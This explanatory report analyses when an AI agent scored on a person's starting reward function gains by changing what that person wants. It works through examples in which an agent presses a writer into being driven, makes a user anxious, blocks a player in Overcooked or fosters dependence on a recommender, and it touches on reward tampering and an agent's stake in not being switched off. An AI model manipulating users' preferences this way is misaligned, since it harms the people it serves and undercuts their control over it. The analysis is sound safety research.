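# When an agent scored on a person's starting reward function has reason to change what the person wants

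## The agent, the person and the score fixed at the start

Designers of artificial agents often state a task as a reward, a number attached to each outcome, and train the agent to collect as much reward as it can. When the agent works for a person, the reward stands in for what that person wants. This works less well the longer the two interact, because people change their minds, and an agent that talks with someone every day can be one of the causes. The designer then has to decide whether to go by the person's judgement when they first asked for help, at each later moment, or at the end.

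*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) illustrates the choice with a woman called Alice. For health reasons, she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. An assistant scored by Alice's first wishes refuses, while one scored by her current wishes places the order. Fixing the score at the start is appealing in a case like hers. It also seems to give the agent no reason to influence Alice's wishes, since whatever she comes to want later will not affect the score, but determining whether this is true requires a precise model.

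### A decision model in which the person can change

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. That probability depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. A reward function gives each step a numerical score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The state is the position of everything on the grid, the actions are moves, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

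A policy is the agent's rule for acting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, defines it as the probability of choosing each feasible action in each state, so a policy may or may not involve chance. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps over which the agent's score is added up. The best policy has the highest expected total over those H steps. Which policy is best can depend on H, because an action that lowers the score at first and raises it later can reduce the total over two steps but increase it over ten.

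An MDP has a single reward function. That is enough for a board game, but it leaves no room for a person who comes to judge the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person's mind;
- Θ, the possible wants of the person, each written θ;
- A, the actions open to the agent;
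- T, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state and the next wants together, given the current state, the current wants and the agent's action;
- R_θ, a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

T updates θ along with the state, so the agent's action at one step can change what the person wants at the next. Each θ has its own complete reward function, which can score any step, including steps at which the person wanted something else. For example, a person can object today to being manipulated next year, even if they would be happy with it then. A policy in this model may depend on the state, the person's current wants and the number of steps left.

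"Wants" is shorthand for what Carroll and colleagues call the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. They informally define R_θ as the output of the best available reward-learning technique, applied to the person in that state. Such techniques do not cleanly separate a preference from a bad mood, a false belief or a full stomach, and whatever they fail to separate counts as part of θ. Carroll and colleagues grant that it is strange to call a change of factual belief a change of reward function, but they keep the broad definition because they doubt that anyone will recover a person's "one true reward function", if there is such a thing. As a result, deceiving a user and changing what the user values can both appear in the model as changes in θ.

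Carroll and colleagues argue that the DR-MDP is needed even though θ could go into the state and a single reward function could take it as an input. If a person would score the same step differently before and after a change of mind, the designer still faces the hard choice of which score to use. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that once preference change is in the model, alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of the evolving preferences count. After that decision, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, though the state must sometimes include the whole history.

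### Two ways of keeping score

Two such decisions matter most here. Write θ0 for the person's wants at the outset and θt for their wants at step t.

| Objective | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Starting-reward | the expected sum, from t = 0 to H−1, of R_θ0(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) |
| Real-time reward | the expected sum, from t = 0 to H−1, of R_θt(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) |

The formulas for the starting-reward objective and real-time reward differ in one subscript. The starting-reward objective, which Carroll and colleagues call "initial reward", scores every step by what the person wanted at the start, while real-time reward scores each step by what the person wants at the time.

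Their example of Bob shows that the choice of subscript can change which policy is best. At each step, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores doing nothing at 10 and exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores further exposure at 100. Over three steps, the real-time reward for exposure is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, against 30 for leaving him alone, so the best real-time policy is to convert him. Over two steps, exposure totals 0 and inaction 20, so it is better to leave him alone. If the original Bob scores every step instead, three exposures total −300, and the agent does best to leave him alone over any number of steps.

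This example strongly supports the fixed score. The real-time agent can raise its score by making Bob easy to please, but the starting-reward agent can't, because it is still scored on Bob's original reward function.

Researchers had already proposed the same remedy, a swap of subscripts, for a related problem in which an agent can tamper with the program that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on "Gödel machines", agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. Schmidhuber proposed that such an agent evaluate each predicted future with its current reward function, whatever function it might have by then. One would expect this to remove the agent's incentive to tamper with its later reward functions, and Everitt and colleagues showed that it does for an agent that plans as though it will control all its own later actions. Among other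 conditions, their result requires the reward function to be "private", meaning that it cannot directly affect the state of the world. The result also concerns software inside the agent, so applying it to what a person wants needs a separate argument.

A fixed score has other advantages. It holds the agent to the request the person actually made, and the designer doesn't have to judge which later changes of mind are genuine. It also resembles a respected view in philosophy. Carroll and colleagues compare it to Derek Parfit's "present aim theory", according to which a person's present aims should guide what it is rational to do, with no special weight for aims the person will have later.

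Still, they reject the inference that an agent with a fixed score has no incentive to influence the person. They describe the intuition behind this inference, call it wrong, and add that the influence a fixed score leads to can be arbitrarily bad when measured by real-time reward. They support this with worked examples in which the best policy under the starting-reward objective changes what the person wants, or keeps the person from changing. They also prove a general theorem about when influence becomes optimal over long horizons, but it concerns real-time reward. They accept that the fixed score removes what they call "direct" incentives. So whether a given agent has reason to influence someone depends on more than the objective. For example, the agent has no reason to influence Bob as he starts out.

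### Training that resembles the fixed score

The starting-reward objective is an idealisation, and Carroll and colleagues claim only that some training methods resemble it. The closest is a version of reward modelling, in which developers first learn a reward function from human feedback and then train an agent to maximise it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a user named Charlie. The developers learn a reward model from Charlie's current preferences, freeze it, and use it to score every turn as they train the chatbot by reinforcement learning over long simulated conversations. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers record his preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

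This reading needs several assumptions. The feedback must reflect what the user wants at the outset, and giving it must not appreciably change those wants. Each step must be a turn of conversation, and training must add up reward over many turns. The reading also depends on three idealisations that Carroll and colleagues use throughout. The state must contain enough information to determine what the person giving feedback wants. People with the same wants in the same state must change in the same way, so that developers can pool data from many users. Training must also cover the range of starting points that the agent will meet in use. The first idealisation is fairly plausible when people rate their own conversations, but much less so when a paid annotator rates somebody else's, as often happens.

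Where the assumptions fail, the learned function blends what many people want in many states of mind. It is still a fixed score, but it may not match anyone's starting wants. The paper classifies such a blend as a "privileged" reward, a single chosen function that may not correspond to any state of mind a person can reach, and predicts that it too will leave the agent with incentives to influence people.

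The usual way of training chatbots from human feedback does not fit the description, because it rewards one response at a time. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) criticise it for this in *CollabLLM*, and their alternative comes much closer. They give a simulated user a goal, let the model answer, and then simulate more of the conversation, up to three further turns in their tests. The score depends on how well the whole conversation serves the original goal. In the document-editing task, the goal is an existing article from the website Medium, and the main measure is how closely the draft extracted from the conversation matches it. A second component rewards engaging conversation and penalises length. The goal is therefore set before the conversation begins and does not change. But Wu and colleagues learn no separate reward model, and three turns is a short horizon. Their trained models also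 helped some of the 201 people in a writing study, whose wants could change, unlike the simulator's goal.

*UserRL* (2025) provides eight environments for training agents on simulated users, and reports that scoring whole trajectories worked better than drawing fine distinctions between turns. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a method that trains a user simulator, freezes it, and then trains the agent on complete conversations with task rewards.

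On the surface, two clinical projects are the most similar to Charlie's chatbot. In *TherapyGym* (2026), training on simulated patients raised a language-model therapist's human-rated clinical skill from 0.15 to 0.57. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that multi-turn training raised a model's score on a clinical rubric from 0.379 to 0.706 over 127 simulated scenarios. Both projects score the model by a professional standard rather than by the patient's opening preferences. That standard may be a better thing to optimise when the patient is troubled, but findings about R_θ0 do not automatically apply to it.

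The simulated user is another source of mismatch. In *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026), the simulator gives a non-committal reply when its instructions don't contain an answer, so that it doesn't introduce a new preference. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and rewards simulated users for staying consistent with an assigned persona. Developers have good reason to do this, because a simulator that drifts at random is poorly suited to training. But an agent trained only with users whose wants are fixed gets no practice at changing them, even if its objective would reward doing so. A comparison of a real system with the DR-MDP should therefore examine the simulator as well as the score.

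Some current work is closer to the other objective, real-time reward. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a conversational model on predictions of how real users will behave later, and their later behaviour reflects what they want at that time.

None of these projects has all the elements of Charlie's chatbot: a score learned at the start from what one person wants, long conversations, and a simulated person who can change. Each element exists separately, and nothing obvious stops a developer from combining them.

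### Nadia's book

A small case makes the objective concrete. Nadia is fictional, a constructed example, and her numbers come from no study.

A woman wants to write a book, and an agent will help her for ten weeks. Her starting reward function gives 1 for each finished chapter and nothing for anything else. If the agent leaves her alone, she finishes a chapter in a given week with probability 0.5. The agent's one alternative is to spend a week making her driven, so that she puts the book ahead of her friends and her sleep. She finishes no chapter that week, but she stays driven afterwards and finishes a chapter in each remaining week with probability 0.9.

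In the DR-MDP for this example, the state is the number of chapters finished so far, and θ has two values, Nadia as she is and Nadia driven. The agent can either leave her alone or spend the week on her. The probabilities above define the transition rule, and H is 10.

The description omits how the driven Nadia would score a chapter, or an evening lost to one. Real-time reward can't be calculated without that information. The starting-reward objective doesn't require it, because Nadia's original reward function is used to score all ten weeks, including those after she has changed. An agent with this objective compares the number of chapters it can expect if it leaves her alone with the number it can expect if it gives up a week to change her. Which number is larger depends on how many weeks remain to make up for the lost one.

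## Finding how a person's later wants can affect the score

The agent that helps Nadia gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it can gain by making her driven, because a driven Nadia finishes more chapters. Her later wants reach the score by this route:

the agent's act → Nadia's wants → what Nadia does → chapters finished → score under R_θ0

Under real-time reward, her wants would also affect the score directly, because they would select the reward function. Fixing the score removes that direct link but leaves the route described above. When Carroll and colleagues grant that a fixed score removes "direct" incentives, they mean incentives that work through the direct link.

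An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how a person's later wants can affect the score. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims to. His AI system can do nothing, or it can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three or four units. If he aims for three, he drinks two, which is what he originally wanted. His original reward function gives two units a score of 0 and one unit a score of −1, so over two or more steps an agent with the starting-reward objective does best by raising his target to three. Charlie is worse off by his new standards, which give the same two units a score of −5 because he worries about his water intake and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues concede that the example is implausible, but each step in it is easy to check.

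The same route can give an agent reason to prevent a change in what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a robot and a human player put onions into pots and deliver finished soups. The player cares about the team's points and, at the start, enjoys delivering soups but not handling onions. Doing a task makes the player like it more. After putting one onion in a pot, the player would like the two tasks equally, and would then choose to spend more time on onions and less on deliveries. The original reward function gives a bonus for deliveries and none for onions, so a robot scored by it has reason to block the player's way to the pot, even when the onion would have earned the team points. Carroll and colleagues argue this without computing the best policy.

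### A condition from backward induction

Backward induction is the usual way to solve a decision problem with a fixed number of steps. It starts by finding the best act at the last step, then uses that result to find the best act one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Applying it to the DR-MDP gives a condition that a model must meet for the agent to gain by controlling what the person wants. The derivation is this report's own, not a theorem of Carroll and colleagues.

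Let V_t(s, θ) be the highest expected total that the agent can still collect from step t onwards, when the world is in state s and the person wants θ. Nothing remains to collect after the last step, so V_H = 0. At every earlier step,

V_t(s, θ) = max over a of E[ R_θ0(s, a, s′) + V_t+1(s′, θ′) ]

Here s′ and θ′ are the state and the person's wants at the next step. The wants θ can change over time, but the starting wants θ0 are constant because no action can change the past.

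Suppose that, given the current state and the agent's act, the probability of each next state s′ does not depend on θ, which describes what the person wants. At the last step, the agent picks the act with the highest expected R_θ0(s, a, s′). Neither this reward function nor the probabilities of s′ involve θ, so the value of the last step depends only on s. One step earlier, the agent picks the act that maximizes the expected reward of that step plus the expected value of the next state. Neither term involves θ, so the value again depends only on s, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier step back to step 0. In any given state, then, the agent can expect the same total whatever the person has come to want, so it gains nothing by controlling θ.

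Bob's case meets this supposition trivially, because the model has only one state. The next state is the same whether or not Bob believes in conspiracies, so an agent scored by his original reward function has nothing to gain from making him believe in them. The best policy in such a model may still change the person's wants as a side effect, and Carroll and colleagues' broad definition of an influence incentive includes those cases too.

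Nadia's case does not meet this condition, because the number of chapters she finishes, and so the value, depends on what she wants (θ). With one week left, the agent can expect Nadia to finish 0.5 of a chapter as she is and 0.9 if she is driven.

The agent can therefore gain by controlling θ only if the next state depends on θ, but that dependence is not enough. The person's wants might affect only parts of the state that never affect the score. For example, a driven Nadia sees less of her friends, but if her friends have no effect on the book, seeing them less doesn't change the score of an agent that collects chapters. The agent might also be able to make up for whatever the person does, say by drafting the chapter itself whenever Nadia doesn't.

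Even when the value varies with θ, changing θ may lose the agent more than it gains. With two weeks left, the agent can expect 1.8 chapters if Nadia is already driven and 1.0 if she stays as she is. But making her driven takes a week, and the remaining week would yield only 0.9 chapters, so the agent does better not to change her.

A badly drawn model can also hide the dependence. Charlie's intake always equals his target minus one, so anyone who knows how much he drinks also knows his target. Once the state is given, θ adds nothing to a forecast of the next state. The model passes the check, and the value depends on the state alone, even though the agent can only raise Charlie's intake by raising his target. This happens because his wants and his behaviour change in the same step. Splitting the step in two, so that the agent first changes Charlie's target and Charlie then decides how much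 to drink, reveals the dependence. The same precaution applies whenever a step is long enough for a person to change their mind and act on it.

### The same check on a causal diagram

People examining a system often know roughly which variables affect which, but not the probabilities. For such cases, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a causal influence diagram, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, and one or more utility nodes stand for the score. They then ask whether the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X, meaning that controlling X is a means of raising the score.

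The simplest illustration is in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the framework. A lecturer who wants students to do well in a test must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can keep the lecture offline but change attendance to what it would have been online. If that would change the expected test results, the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance.

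In general, let U be the total score, and let U_X_d be the score when the agent follows its actual policy but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every best policy, the expected values of U_X_d and U differ. This comparison measures only the decision's effect on the score through X. If every best policy alters X but X does not affect the score, the change is a side effect, so the two expectations are equal and the agent has no such incentive.

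Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a directed path, following the arrows, from the decision through X to a utility node. The lecturer's diagram has such a path through attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would benefit if fewer students fell ill, but no arrow leads from the decision to illness, so the lecturer has no such incentive there. The path requirement means that the agent must be able to affect the variable and the variable must be able to affect the score. Carey and colleagues had criticized an older definition for omitting the first condition, since it gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign at once even if the program had no way to do so.

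If the diagram has no path, no model that fits it contains the incentive, but a path guarantees only that at least one such model does. Carey and colleagues prove this guarantee by constructing a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so the decision passes unchanged to the score. Other models with the same arrows may contain no incentive, for instance because two effects cancel. The diagram can therefore be used to rule out the incentive, as the backward-induction condition can, but not to establish that a particular system has it.

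Everitt and colleagues work with a single decision, whereas Nadia's agent makes one every week, but they note that the choice of a whole policy can serve as the single decision. With two weeks left, the best policy leaves Nadia alone and yields an expected total of 1.0 chapter. Suppose the policy stays the same, but in the last week Nadia has the wants she would have had if the agent had spent the previous week making her driven. The expected total becomes 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The two totals differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on her wants, even though it does best not to change them. This is because the comparison gives the agent a driven Nadia without using up the week it would take to make her driven. A positive result therefore means that her wants can affect the agent's score, but a diagram without numbers cannot show whether the agent would score higher by changing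 them.

Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their criteria cannot compare the strength of two incentives, that whoever draws the diagram must know the causal relations, and that changing relations are hard to represent in a causal diagram. Lack of causal knowledge is the most serious of these problems when the variable is a person's state of mind, because an arrow omitted out of ignorance looks like evidence of safety. But the designer chooses the objective, and so knows at least which variables feed into the score.

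### A recommender scored by the user's original opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to an algorithm that recommends a series of posts to a user. The designers want clicks, and they do not want the algorithm to use polarising posts to make the user click more predictably. In the diagram, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the influenced opinions affect the clicks. The path

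posts → influenced opinions → clicks

makes an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions possible. It may be easier, for example, to predict what an emotional user will click on, in which case the algorithm can gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

Their remedy is to score the algorithm on predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts whether the user, with their original opinions, would click on each post. The algorithm still has reason to show posts that the user would originally have liked, but it no longer has an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. Carey and colleagues, who use the same example, explain that this incentive exists only if the posts influence the user's opinions and those opinions influence the objective. Designers can do little to stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can keep those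 opinions from affecting the objective.

The fixed score works best in this case because of the rest of the diagram. The user's only action in this model is clicking, and the new score ignores real clicks, so the influenced opinions have no path to the score.

A small hypothetical addition to the diagram reopens the route. Suppose that the user's later opinions affect whether they come back tomorrow, and that the algorithm adds up predicted clicks over all the posts it gets to show. The predictions still rest on the user's original opinions, as before. But a user who leaves sees no more posts, so the diagram gains the path

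posts → influenced opinions → return visits → posts shown → predicted clicks

Now the algorithm could raise its score by making the user dependent on the service. The scoring rule is still fixed, as in the original example, and only the user's part in producing the score has changed.

Nadia's agent has the same problem, but it is harder to avoid. Predicted clicks can reasonably replace real ones, but a prediction of the chapters that the original Nadia would have written can't replace a book. To reward finished chapters while ignoring whatever the agent gained through changes in her wants, a designer would need a path-specific objective, which counts effects along some causal paths and not others.

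Even in the original example, whether the remedy works depends on how the designers train the predictor. If they train it on people who have scrolled through many posts, its predictions will include the effect of earlier posts on later clicks, and the algorithm can again score higher by changing opinions, or at least by acting as though it had changed them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own. Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post when collecting training data.

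Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. Someone might model Nadia with "hours at her desk" as part of the state, draw no arrow from her wants to those hours, and conclude that her wants are irrelevant to the score. The agent would still have an incentive to control the hours, and the acts that keep her at her desk might also make her driven. When a diagram shows no path through a person's wants, it is worth looking for a path through habits, moods or routines that change along with them.

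### A fixed objective and a changeable person

Work on agents that learn their objective includes a similar-sounding guarantee that readers can easily mistake for one about the person. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function from people while pursuing it. Such an agent may be able to steer what it learns towards something easy to achieve. They call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent cannot do this, because facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them.

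Formally, let μ be a possible environment and h the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the probability it assigns to each reward function R has the form

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The environment fixes the probability of R. The history enters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer as final. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, giving a reward of 10 where the doctor's gives 1. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child in effect chooses a career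 by choosing whom to ask. They call this process "riggable" because the agent's policy can shift the reward function it expects to end up with.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid that contained both parents, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. In one version both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent could learn this. The riggable agent avoided the parents, because its reward function stayed an even mixture of the two careers as long as it did not ask. It went for the money and collected a nominal 4.9, but it earned −0.1 by the reward function the mother would have named. An agent with an uninfluenceable process fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

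The starting-reward objective gives the same protection. Armstrong and colleagues compare an agent that must maximise a reward "written in this envelope an hour ago" with one that must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour. The second agent can write its own reward, but the first cannot change what was already written. Similarly, an agent cannot change R_θ0 once the developers have recorded it.

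In Armstrong and colleagues' framework, a reward function R assigns a number to a complete history, which can include whatever the agent observes people doing. Their definition limits how the agent's policy can affect which R applies, but not how the policy affects the history that R scores. The agent can therefore affect the score through Nadia, who wrote the note, because what it observes her doing is part of that history. If the envelope says to count her chapters, the agent cannot rewrite the instruction, but it can still change what she wants, which may change the count.

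The word "uninfluenceable" makes the confusion more likely because it can describe either an objective or a person. Carroll and colleagues apply it to a person whose wants would develop in the same way under every policy. That is a much stronger condition than having an uninfluenceable objective, and few people who talk with an agent every day will meet it. A reader who finds the word in a safety argument should check which one it describes.

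The objective is also protected only while it is actually fixed. Suppose the agent is unsure what Nadia wanted at the start, asks her in week six, and treats her answer as final. If she is driven by then, she may remember having wanted the book more than anything, and her later wants will have determined the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A developer who claims that an agent has a fixed score should therefore be able to say when the score was recorded and what could still change it.

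### Questions to ask of a system

Nobody has the full transition rule for a deployed system, but an evaluator can usually list what the person does that could affect the outcomes being scored. For a trained agent, the list should also cover the real or simulated people it met in training. If the answer to any of the questions below is "yes", the person's later wants can probably affect the state, and the evaluator then has to work out how large the effect is and what the agent would give up to influence the person. If all four answers are "no", such an effect is much less likely, though the person's wants might still act through somebody else, such as an editor whom Nadia persuades to extend a deadline.

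- Does the person do any of the work that the score counts, or can they undo it? Nadia writes the chapters, Charlie drinks the water, and Alice can order fast food without her assistant.
- Does the agent need the person's consent? If the agent may send out the manuscript only when Nadia approves it, and her original reward function values publication, a Nadia who approves more readily is worth more to the agent.
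- Does the person supply something the agent needs, such as money, time, information or access? The user who returns to the recommender each day supplies the attention without which it can show no posts.
- Can the person stop, correct or replace the agent? If Alice can switch off an assistant that refuses her fast food, then what she wants later decides whether it will still be there to protect what she wanted first.

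## Calculating when it pays to change what the person works for

Whether Nadia's agent scores higher by giving up a week to make her driven depends on how many weeks remain, how much more she writes afterwards, and whether her starting reward function penalizes the change.

### Nadia's ten weeks

If the agent leaves Nadia alone for all ten weeks, it can expect 10 × 0.5 = 5 chapters. If it spends the first week making her driven, she finishes nothing that week, and it can expect 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 chapters from the other nine. An agent with the starting-reward objective therefore does best to change her.

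In the week the agent spends changing Nadia, it loses the half chapter she would have been expected to write. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of loss the "opportunity cost" of influence. Once she is driven, she writes an extra 0.4 of a chapter each week. It takes two such weeks to make up for the loss, so influence produces more chapters overall only if the agent has at least three weeks, one to change her and two to benefit.

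| Weeks | Leave her alone | Make her driven in week one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 52 | 26.0 | 45.9 | 19.9 |

If influencing Nadia would increase the total number of chapters, the agent should start at once. Waiting until the second of ten weeks gives 0.5 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.7 chapters, and each further week of delay loses another 0.4. The best policy is to make Nadia driven if she isn't already and at least three weeks remain, and otherwise to leave her alone.

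This result does not require the agent to be very persuasive. Suppose a week of pressure works only with probability r and otherwise leaves Nadia as she was. With ten weeks left, the agent gives up 0.5 of a chapter for a probability r of gaining 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 chapters, so trying is worthwhile on average whenever r is above 0.5/3.6, or about 14%. Slower persuasion has a more noticeable effect. If it took three weeks to make her driven, the agent would give up 1.5 chapters and need four driven weeks to come out ahead, so influence would be worthwhile only with at least seven weeks left.

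### Which horizon counts

"Horizon" can refer to the length of the whole task or to how far the agent looks ahead each time it plans. Carroll and colleagues treat these as separate cases because the best action can differ between them. An agent that helps Nadia for ten weeks but never looks more than two weeks ahead compares 1.0 with 0.9 every Monday and never tries to change what she wants. If it looks three weeks ahead, it starts trying to change what she wants in the first week. An agent that replans may also score each new plan by what the person wants at the time of planning, and then it no longer has the starting-reward objective.

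An agent that looks only a short way ahead can also have reason to change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe recommender systems that choose one item at a time, using predictions of a long-term measure such as whether the user will still be there months later. If the developers keep retraining the predictor on the results of the system's own choices, this is effectively a standard method of improving a long-horizon policy, and the system's effective horizon becomes that of the measure. Carroll and colleagues add that good predictions are hard to obtain and that real platforms change too much for the argument to apply exactly. Still, an agent that chose each week's act by the predicted length of Nadia's finished book could learn to press her without planning beyond the week.

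A longer horizon can also give the agent less reason to influence the person, because the score then includes losses that the influence causes later. Suppose that a driven Nadia can keep going for nine weeks and then gives up writing for good. Over twenty weeks, making her driven at the outset yields 8.1 chapters, and leaving her alone yields 10. The agent can do better than both by leaving her alone for ten weeks and making her driven in the eleventh. It can then expect 5 + 8.1 = 13.1 chapters, because she gives up writing only after the last week that counts. If the task is made longer still, the agent has the same reason to make her driven, but later.

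Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same feature, although it uses real-time reward. A recommender can show a reader clickbait, which scores well at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. The best policy holds the clickbait back until the last step, when there are no later recommendations to affect.

The paper's theorem on long horizons uses a comparison like the one between Nadia's 0.9 and 0.5. It covers models in which the person has two possible wants, transitions are deterministic and the change is irreversible. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. But the theorem is about real-time reward, and Nadia's agent has a different objective and a model that involves chance. The conclusion about her therefore depends on the calculations in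 the table, and another person's case would need separate calculations.

### A charge for being pressed

So far, Nadia's starting reward function has counted only chapters. Most people would also mind their assistant pressing them. Suppose her starting reward function deducts c chapters for the week in which the agent presses her. Over ten weeks, pressing her then scores 8.1 − c and leaving her alone scores 5, so the agent presses her only if c is below 3.1. If she would rather lose four chapters than be pressed, c is above 4 and the agent leaves her alone.

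However, a single deduction must be larger to deter the agent over a longer horizon. Over H weeks, the agent presses Nadia if the deduction c is below 0.4H − 0.9, which is 0.3 at three weeks and 19.9 at a year. A deduction that protects her during a ten-week project may be far too small for an assistant that she keeps for years.

A recurring penalty has a different effect. Suppose she minds losing her evenings with friends, and her starting reward function deducts d for every week in which she is driven and doesn't see them. Each driven week is then worth 0.4 − d more to the agent than an ordinary one. Over ten weeks, pressing her raises the agent's total score only if d is below about 0.34. If d is 0.4 or more, pressing her doesn't raise the total over any horizon, because driven weeks are worth no more than ordinary ones and so can't make up for the lost week. When a reward function penalises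 influence, it therefore helps an evaluator to check whether the penalty applies once, to the act, or for as long as the effects last.

### Why a learned reward function may leave the charge out

These thresholds assume that the agent's score includes a penalty of the right size for pressing Nadia. But the reward function that developers learn from her may well leave out any objection she has to being pressed.

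One obstacle is the form of the reward function. In the DR-MDP, R_θ(s, a, s′) can penalize the act of pressing Nadia, but it can't directly score the resulting change in her wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a reward function in their model can evaluate influence only implicitly, and they suggest letting it score changes from one set of wants to another. Without that, a penalty for "pressing Nadia" doesn't cover other ways of influencing her. The agent might tell her every day about a friend whose novel has just sold. If that makes her equally driven and nobody has listed it as pressure, the agent avoids the penalty.

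The penalty for changing what the person wants also has to be learned from feedback. Carroll and colleagues treat reward learning as asking a person, in their present state of mind, to value each possible step. In practice, developers collect only a sample of these values. If they ask Nadia to compare drafts and chapter plans, her answers will contain nothing about an agent spending a week trying to change what she wants. The learned function still assigns a value to doing that, but it extrapolates the value from her views on chapters.

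Even if the developers do ask, Nadia may misjudge what she is rating. The usual methods assume that people know all the relevant facts and are more likely to choose an option the better it is. Carroll and colleagues point out that people giving feedback often lack those facts. A week of pressure may look to Nadia like warm encouragement. If she rates it highly because she doesn't foresee its effect on her, the learned function rewards the influence instead of penalizing it, and influencing her becomes worthwhile for the agent sooner than the table suggests.

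The penalty is also hard to size correctly, because the amount needed to protect her grows with the number of weeks. Her answer to a simple question such as "how much would you dislike this?" need not grow with the horizon, since the question doesn't mention it. Carroll and colleagues consider a related suggestion about Bob, whom exposure turns into a conspiracy theorist: if he truly objects to the change, his original reward function should penalise it more heavily the longer the horizon. They reply that the converted Bob could raise the numbers in his own reward function in response, and that this could continue indefinitely. Their reply applies to real-time reward, where both Bobs contribute to the total. Under the starting-reward objective, only the original Bob's numbers count, so this escalation can't occur. He, or whoever records his wants, would still have to know how long the agent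 will be at work and set the penalty accordingly.

### Charlie's target

Carroll and colleagues' example of Charlie, who always drinks one unit of water less than he aims to, shows what happens when the charge is missing. His reward function combines his disappointment at missing his target with an "anxiety cost" for how much he worries about his intake.

His starting reward function gives −1 for one unit and 0 for two, so an agent that leaves him alone for ten steps scores −10. An agent that immediately raises his target from two to three scores −1, all from the first step, before the change affects what he drinks. Unlike Nadia's agent, it gives up no reward in the meantime, so a horizon of two steps is enough for the change to raise its total score.

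Under real-time reward, Charlie scores two units at −5 after the change, so ten steps with the higher target total −1 − 9 × 5 = −46, compared with −10 if the agent does nothing. The agent with real-time reward therefore leaves Charlie alone, while the agent with the fixed score makes him anxious, which is the reverse of Bob's case.

This happens because the penalty for anxiety depends on the target of whichever Charlie is doing the scoring. The original Charlie is not anxious, so his reward function gives two units a 0, even if he would have hated the idea of being frightened into drinking them. If his starting reward function deducted 1 or more for each step spent in that state, raising his target would no longer increase the agent's score over any horizon. A larger deduction seems consistent with the later Charlie's rewards: if missing a target by one unit still subtracts 1, worry accounts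 for the other 4 of his −5.

The lack of a penalty for changing the person also affects a much stricter criterion that Carroll and colleagues propose. It requires every version of the person to score the agent's policy at least as highly as inaction. Raising Charlie's target to three meets this criterion because every version of him prefers two units to one, and the worry included in each version's scores is the same whatever the agent does. None of those scores includes a penalty for moving him from one version to another. Carroll and colleagues classify this policy as hard to assess, but they classify converting Bob as undesirable.

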